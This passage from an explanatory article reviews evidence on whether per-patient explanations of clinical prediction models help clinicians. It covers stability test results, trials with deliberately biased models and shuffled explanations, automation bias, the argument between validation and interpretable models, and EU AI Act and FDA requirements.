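| Failure for one patient | At least 2 conflicts in 20 comparisons with the displayed explanation; rule fixed before the team ran any explanations |
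| Patients | Random samples of 241 patients not on dialysis and 59 on dialysis; one random record each; no training patients; outcomes hidden from the team |
| Missing results | None; the program explained every record |
| Rerun test | Not on dialysis: 5 of 241 failed (2.1%, upper bound 4.3%). Dialysis: 6 of 59 failed (10%, upper bound 19%). Weighted estimate for all patients: 2.4% |
| Neighbour test, measurements varied within laboratory error | Not on dialysis: 12 of 241 failed (5.0%, upper bound 7.9%). Dialysis: 9 of 59 failed (15%, upper bound 25%) |
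| Retraining test, 20 bootstrap models | Not on dialysis: 48 of 241 failed (20%, upper bound 25%). Dialysis: 21 of 59 failed (36%, upper bound 47%) |
| Distribution of rerun conflicts | No conflicts for 262 patients, one for 27, two or more for 11; those 11 patients account for 52 of the 79 conflicts; worst patient, 9 of 20 |
| Who failed the rerun test | Six dialysis patients; the other five had predicted risks between 12% and 18%, close to the background average of 15% |
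| Faithfulness test | Replacing the three leading features moved the prediction more than replacing three random ones for 281 of 300 patients; with a constant explanation, 204 of 300 |
| Conclusion | The results support the claim for patients not on dialysis but not for dialysis patients, whose display will carry a warning until the team has retested with more subsets |
| Retest | Before use at another hospital, and after any change to the model, background patients, laboratory methods or explanation software |

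## What per-patient explanations do for clinicians' decisions

An explanation method can pass every test of stability and faithfulness and still not help clinicians. Explanations improve decisions only if they lead clinicians to accept more correct predictions or reject more wrong ones. To test this, researchers have to show clinicians the same predictions with and without explanations.

### A randomised trial with biased predictions

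Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran a trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

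Each clinician assessed two patients without AI, then six with a model's predictions. Three predictions came from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A random half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were heatmaps of the X-ray regions that had influenced the model.

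Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how far it moved from there, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, the heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but the interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but even a 7.2-point improvement would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

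These averages also imply that a minority of biased predictions can cancel the benefit of good ones. With heatmaps, the 4.4-point gain from good predictions and the 9.1-point loss from biased ones cancel out when about 33% of predictions are biased. Without heatmaps, the gain and loss cancel out at about 20%. All four estimates are uncertain, so the true percentages could be quite different.

The result may not carry over to feature-importance lists. For the model biased by age, the heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density, which a clinician had to recognize as a sign of old age. A list would have put "age 83" at the top. That is easier to read, but a clinician might not see it as a fault, since pneumonia is more common in old people. Vignettes also differ from ward work, where a clinician who doubts a prediction can examine the patient again or order another test, but may have less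 time to think.

### Experiments with feature-importance lists

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested feature-importance lists based on an extension of Shapley values that also credits pairs of features. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients three times, at least a week apart, first without AI, then with the model's recommended dose, and finally with both the dose and its explanation. A panel of three specialists supplied the reference doses.

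| | No AI | Dose only | Dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the panel's dose | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The explanation's own effect is the difference between the last two columns. The doses moved 0.12 units closer to the panel's, a change that was not statistically significant. Some of that change may have come from practice, because the clinicians saw the same patients each time and always in this order.

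In a further test on ten cases, the researchers kept the recommended doses but shuffled the explanations, so that features appeared with other features' contributions. The benefit of the AI shrank and in some comparisons turned into harm, especially for junior doctors. This is the most direct evidence that a wrong explanation can do damage even when the advice is unchanged, and it gives hospitals a practical reason to care about sign flips. But the benefit score combined accuracy with confidence, so a doctor who sensibly became less confident after noticing that the explanation made no sense would also have lowered the score.

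The unshuffled explanations had been adjusted to agree with doctors, which makes them a poor tool for finding where the model disagrees with doctors. He and colleagues added penalties that pushed the explanations towards medical knowledge, and specialists revised the penalties until the lists looked right to them. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had been halved the day before and the blood sugar after lunch had risen. The original explanation counted this combination as a reason for a lower dose, which is medically wrong, and the revised one counted it as a reason for a higher dose. If the model had in fact responded in the wrong direction, the revision hid the error from the doctor. After the revisions, the overlap between the features the specialists chose and the explanation's top ten rose from 58.6% to 80.6%.

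Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested an AI system with 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians. The system combined a feature-importance list with a chart of the patient's risk over time, comparisons with other patients and a recommendation written by a language model. The clinicians reported a lower workload and more confidence, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Senior clinicians used the system to challenge the prediction and took slightly longer, while junior clinicians used it more to organise their own analysis. The experiment can't separate the effects of the four components, and 16 people are too few to detect a small change in accuracy.

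Explanations of images have similarly added little to the effect of the predictions alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw explanations. The second increase was not statistically significant.

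#### Acceptance of right and wrong advice

Many studies measure how often clinicians agree with the model, or how much they like the explanation. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians saw predictions of whether patients would need hospital admission, explained by SHAP and two other methods. They agreed with 86% of the predictions on average, and often agreed when the model was wrong. Every prediction came with an explanation, so the study can't show whether the clinicians would have been more sceptical without one.

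An acceptance rate is also a poor measure of clinicians' judgement. Suppose a model is right for 80 of 100 patients, and two clinicians each accept 86 of its predictions.

| | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician A | 69 of 80 | 17 of 20 |
| Clinician B | 80 of 80 | 6 of 20 |

Clinician A accepts right and wrong predictions at about the same rate, so the model's errors go uncorrected, while Clinician B catches most of them. Readers could not distinguish the two clinicians from a study that reported only the 86%.

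Some studies measure clinicians' opinions of explanations rather than their decisions. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff about three explanations of one prediction, and most preferred SHAP for its clear chart. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a report based on SHAP increased their trust, and nine would have been comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. More trust is a benefit only if the predictions are accurate enough to justify it. Clinicians who like a chart also may not know what to do with it. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, doctors and nurses read a feature-importance chart correctly, but the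 doctors asked how anyone would act on it and the nurses doubted that they would use it.

Other experiments show participants only correct advice from the model. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that decisions were better with explanations in one such experiment, but explanations that only made people more likely to follow the advice would have produced the same result.

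Studies that include wrong advice have conflicting results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a scoping review, describes an experiment in which clinicians with explanations did better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones, but also lists it among three experiments in which people relied on the AI too much. Haas and colleagues describe another in which radiologists with heatmaps were more accurate overall but overruled the model's errors less often. Overall accuracy can rise even as clinicians accept more bad advice if most of the advice is right, because the gain from accepting more good advice outweighs the loss.

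Experience doesn't have a consistent effect either. Junior doctors gained most from the insulin explanations and were harmed most by the shuffled ones. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin disease in which experienced doctors resisted incorrect advice better than lay people. But among the ten clinicians in the hospital-admission study, the more experienced ones agreed with the model more.

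### Whether to show explanations at the bedside

#### Relying on validation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods can't reassure a clinician about an individual decision, and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation of the model instead. The argument is persuasive because an explanation can look equally sensible for a right prediction and a wrong one. If lactate, age and creatinine lead the list for a patient who will die and for another who will recover, the list doesn't help the clinician tell them apart. Validation is more useful because it can show, for example, that 390 of the last 1,000 patients with a predicted risk near 40% died. Doctors already rely on similar evidence when they prescribe drugs that trials have shown to work but whose mechanism nobody fully understands.

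The trial by Jabbour and colleagues supports this view, though critics can overstate its results. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which favours verification over explanation, cites the 9.1-point loss of accuracy with explanations in a passage on how transparency can backfire. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points without explanations, so the heatmaps didn't cause the loss, although they failed to prevent it.

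One alternative to explaining doubtful predictions is to withhold them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who made treatment decisions for patients with acute respiratory failure. Clinicians who saw inaccurate predictions did worse than they did without AI, and withholding those predictions restored part of the lost accuracy. But when predictions were withheld, clinicians more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment, perhaps because they took the missing prediction as reassurance. This happened only among clinicians who were new to AI. A real system would also have to detect its own inaccurate predictions.

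Validating a model doesn't help if nobody acts on its output. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) examines a system in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognise about 75% of cardiac arrests. In a study of past calls, the system recognised more, and sooner, sometimes by minutes. But a randomised trial found no significant difference between dispatchers who received the alerts and those who didn't, because dispatchers rarely acted on the alerts adequately.

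Amann and colleagues suspect a lack of trust, and they point to the many false alarms as well as the missing explanations. False alarms are hard to avoid because fewer than 1% of calls concern a cardiac arrest. A hypothetical system that caught 85 of 100 arrests and wrongly flagged 2% of 9,900 other calls would raise 198 false alarms, more than two for every correct one. Showing dispatchers the words that triggered an alert might help them dismiss false alarms quickly, but it might also lead them to dismiss correct ones, and the trial didn't test either effect.

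Supporters of validation should change their minds if explanations make clinicians better at rejecting wrong predictions without making them reject more correct ones. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (Stan, Stiglic and Juarez, 2026) calls for experiments that could show this, in which researchers keep the predictions the same, vary only the explanation, and measure error detection, time and workload alongside clinicians' opinions. Such a trial of feature-importance lists would need far more than eight or sixteen clinicians.

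#### Using a model that needs no separate explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can understand directly, instead of explaining a black box afterwards. For example, a score could give 3 points for a lactate above 4 mmol/L, 2 for an age above 70 and 1 for a creatinine above 2 mg/dL. A doctor can add up the points by hand and see that a patient scored 5 because of lactate and age. Since the points are both the model and the explanation, the explanation always matches the model and stays the same on a rerun.

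This removes two of the problems described in earlier sections, but the score still jumps at each cut-off, and retraining can still change the weights and a patient's predicted risk. Amann and colleagues add that such models are understandable only if they are small and use familiar features. They also cite evidence that people can be worse at spotting a transparent model's errors, possibly because they have too much information to process. A transparent model may therefore need the same trials with clinicians as a model with added explanations.

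Accuracy is the main point of dispute. *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features*, a study of thickened heart muscle, cites Rudin and concludes that interpretability need not reduce performance. But it uses SHAP to explain its predictions, which isn't what Rudin means by an interpretable model. Zhang and colleagues accept explanations of a black box if developers test their stability and validate them clinically, but want an interpretable model as a benchmark when it performs about as well.

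The breast cancer study and others like it could settle, case by case, whether to use a simple score or a complex model. A team would develop the simple score as carefully as the complex model and test both on patients from another hospital. If the complex model correctly identified many more patients who needed treatment, with no more false alarms, Rudin's supporters would have to explain why those additional patients should go untreated. The complex model would be hard to justify if the two performed equally well, because it needs a second program to explain it.

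#### Checking the data and looking again

Defenders of bedside explanations can argue that a list of important features helps a busy clinician decide what to check, without claiming that it proves the prediction right. Suppose a nurse enters a lactate of 2.4 as 24, and the predicted risk jumps to 85%. Validation on thousands of past patients wouldn't reveal this mistake. A clinician who sees "lactate 24: +60 points" at the top of the list would know to check that value first, while one who sees only the 85% would have to search through thirty measurements.

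Explanations might also prompt clinicians to reconsider when the data are correct. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, clinicians compared the list with their own view of the patient. Disagreement didn't necessarily reduce their trust, and it often made them reconsider when the system gave plausible evidence. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a study in which radiologists did better with explanations of the particular case than with explanations based on typical examples. That comparison doesn't show that per-patient explanations are better than none.

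Both arguments hold only if the method is reliable. If a rerun moves the mistyped lactate from first place to sixth, the clinician may never check it, and if unimportant features reach the top by chance, clinicians will waste time on them. Passing the tests of stability and faithfulness is a reason to try a method with clinicians, but it doesn't show that they will catch more errors. If the model is biased, a faithful, stable list may even make the bias more convincing, because clinicians will see the same plausible reason every time.

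A trial could test the first argument by planting typing errors in some patients' records. One group of clinicians would see only the prediction, another would also see the feature-importance list, and a third would see the prediction with any unusual measurements highlighted. The third group matters because a simple range check would also flag a lactate of 24. Defenders would have good evidence if the second group caught more errors than both of the others. If highlighting worked as well, a hospital could get the same benefit without an explanation method. The experiments described above tested biased models, wrong advice and shuffled explanations, not data errors.

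Hospital staff want different things from an explanation. In some of the studies covered by *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, they wanted to understand the output and had no interest in how the model worked. They also worried that less experienced colleagues would follow recommendations automatically. A hospital could ask clinicians to record their own assessment before they see the prediction and its explanation. This would take time, so the hospital would need to test it too.

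### Reporting guidance and law

TRIPOD+AI sets out what researchers should report about a clinical prediction model, and PROBAST+AI helps readers judge its risk of bias. Zhang and colleagues say that both focus on complete methods and bias rather than on how to check explanations, and therefore propose adding stability tests. These tests need not cover individual patients' explanations. CLIX-M, a more specialised checklist developed with clinicians, is for evaluating explanations in clinical decision support.

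In its guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration asks developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review the reasoning. Jabbour and colleagues designed their trial partly because nobody had established that such explanations reduce the harm from a model's errors. Their results show that giving clinicians an explanation to review is not enough to reduce that harm, though they don't show that review is pointless.

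Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Explainable AI in Healthcare* that the EU AI Act does not require SHAP, heatmaps or any other particular explanation method. Developers of high-risk systems must give hospitals enough information to interpret a system's output, understand its limits and oversee its use. The Act also requires these systems to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but this requirement does not mention whether similar patients get similar explanations.

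Article 86 of the Act gives individuals a right to an explanation, but it covers only some clinical systems. It applies when an organisation uses certain listed high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone, and that person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes systems that classify emergency calls, triage emergency patients or assess eligibility for public healthcare. The Copenhagen dispatch system is of this kind. A model that predicts sepsis on a ward would usually be high-risk because it is a medical device, but that alone doesn't bring it under Article 86.

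A person with this right can ask for a clear and meaningful account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. That includes what the doctor or dispatcher did with the prediction, which a list of SHAP values doesn't show. The article doesn't require anyone to check whether the account would be the same if the hospital ran the explanation again.

The EU has also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, such as emergency triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 86 depends on the same list of uses, so it is unclear how far patients can rely on it before December 2027.
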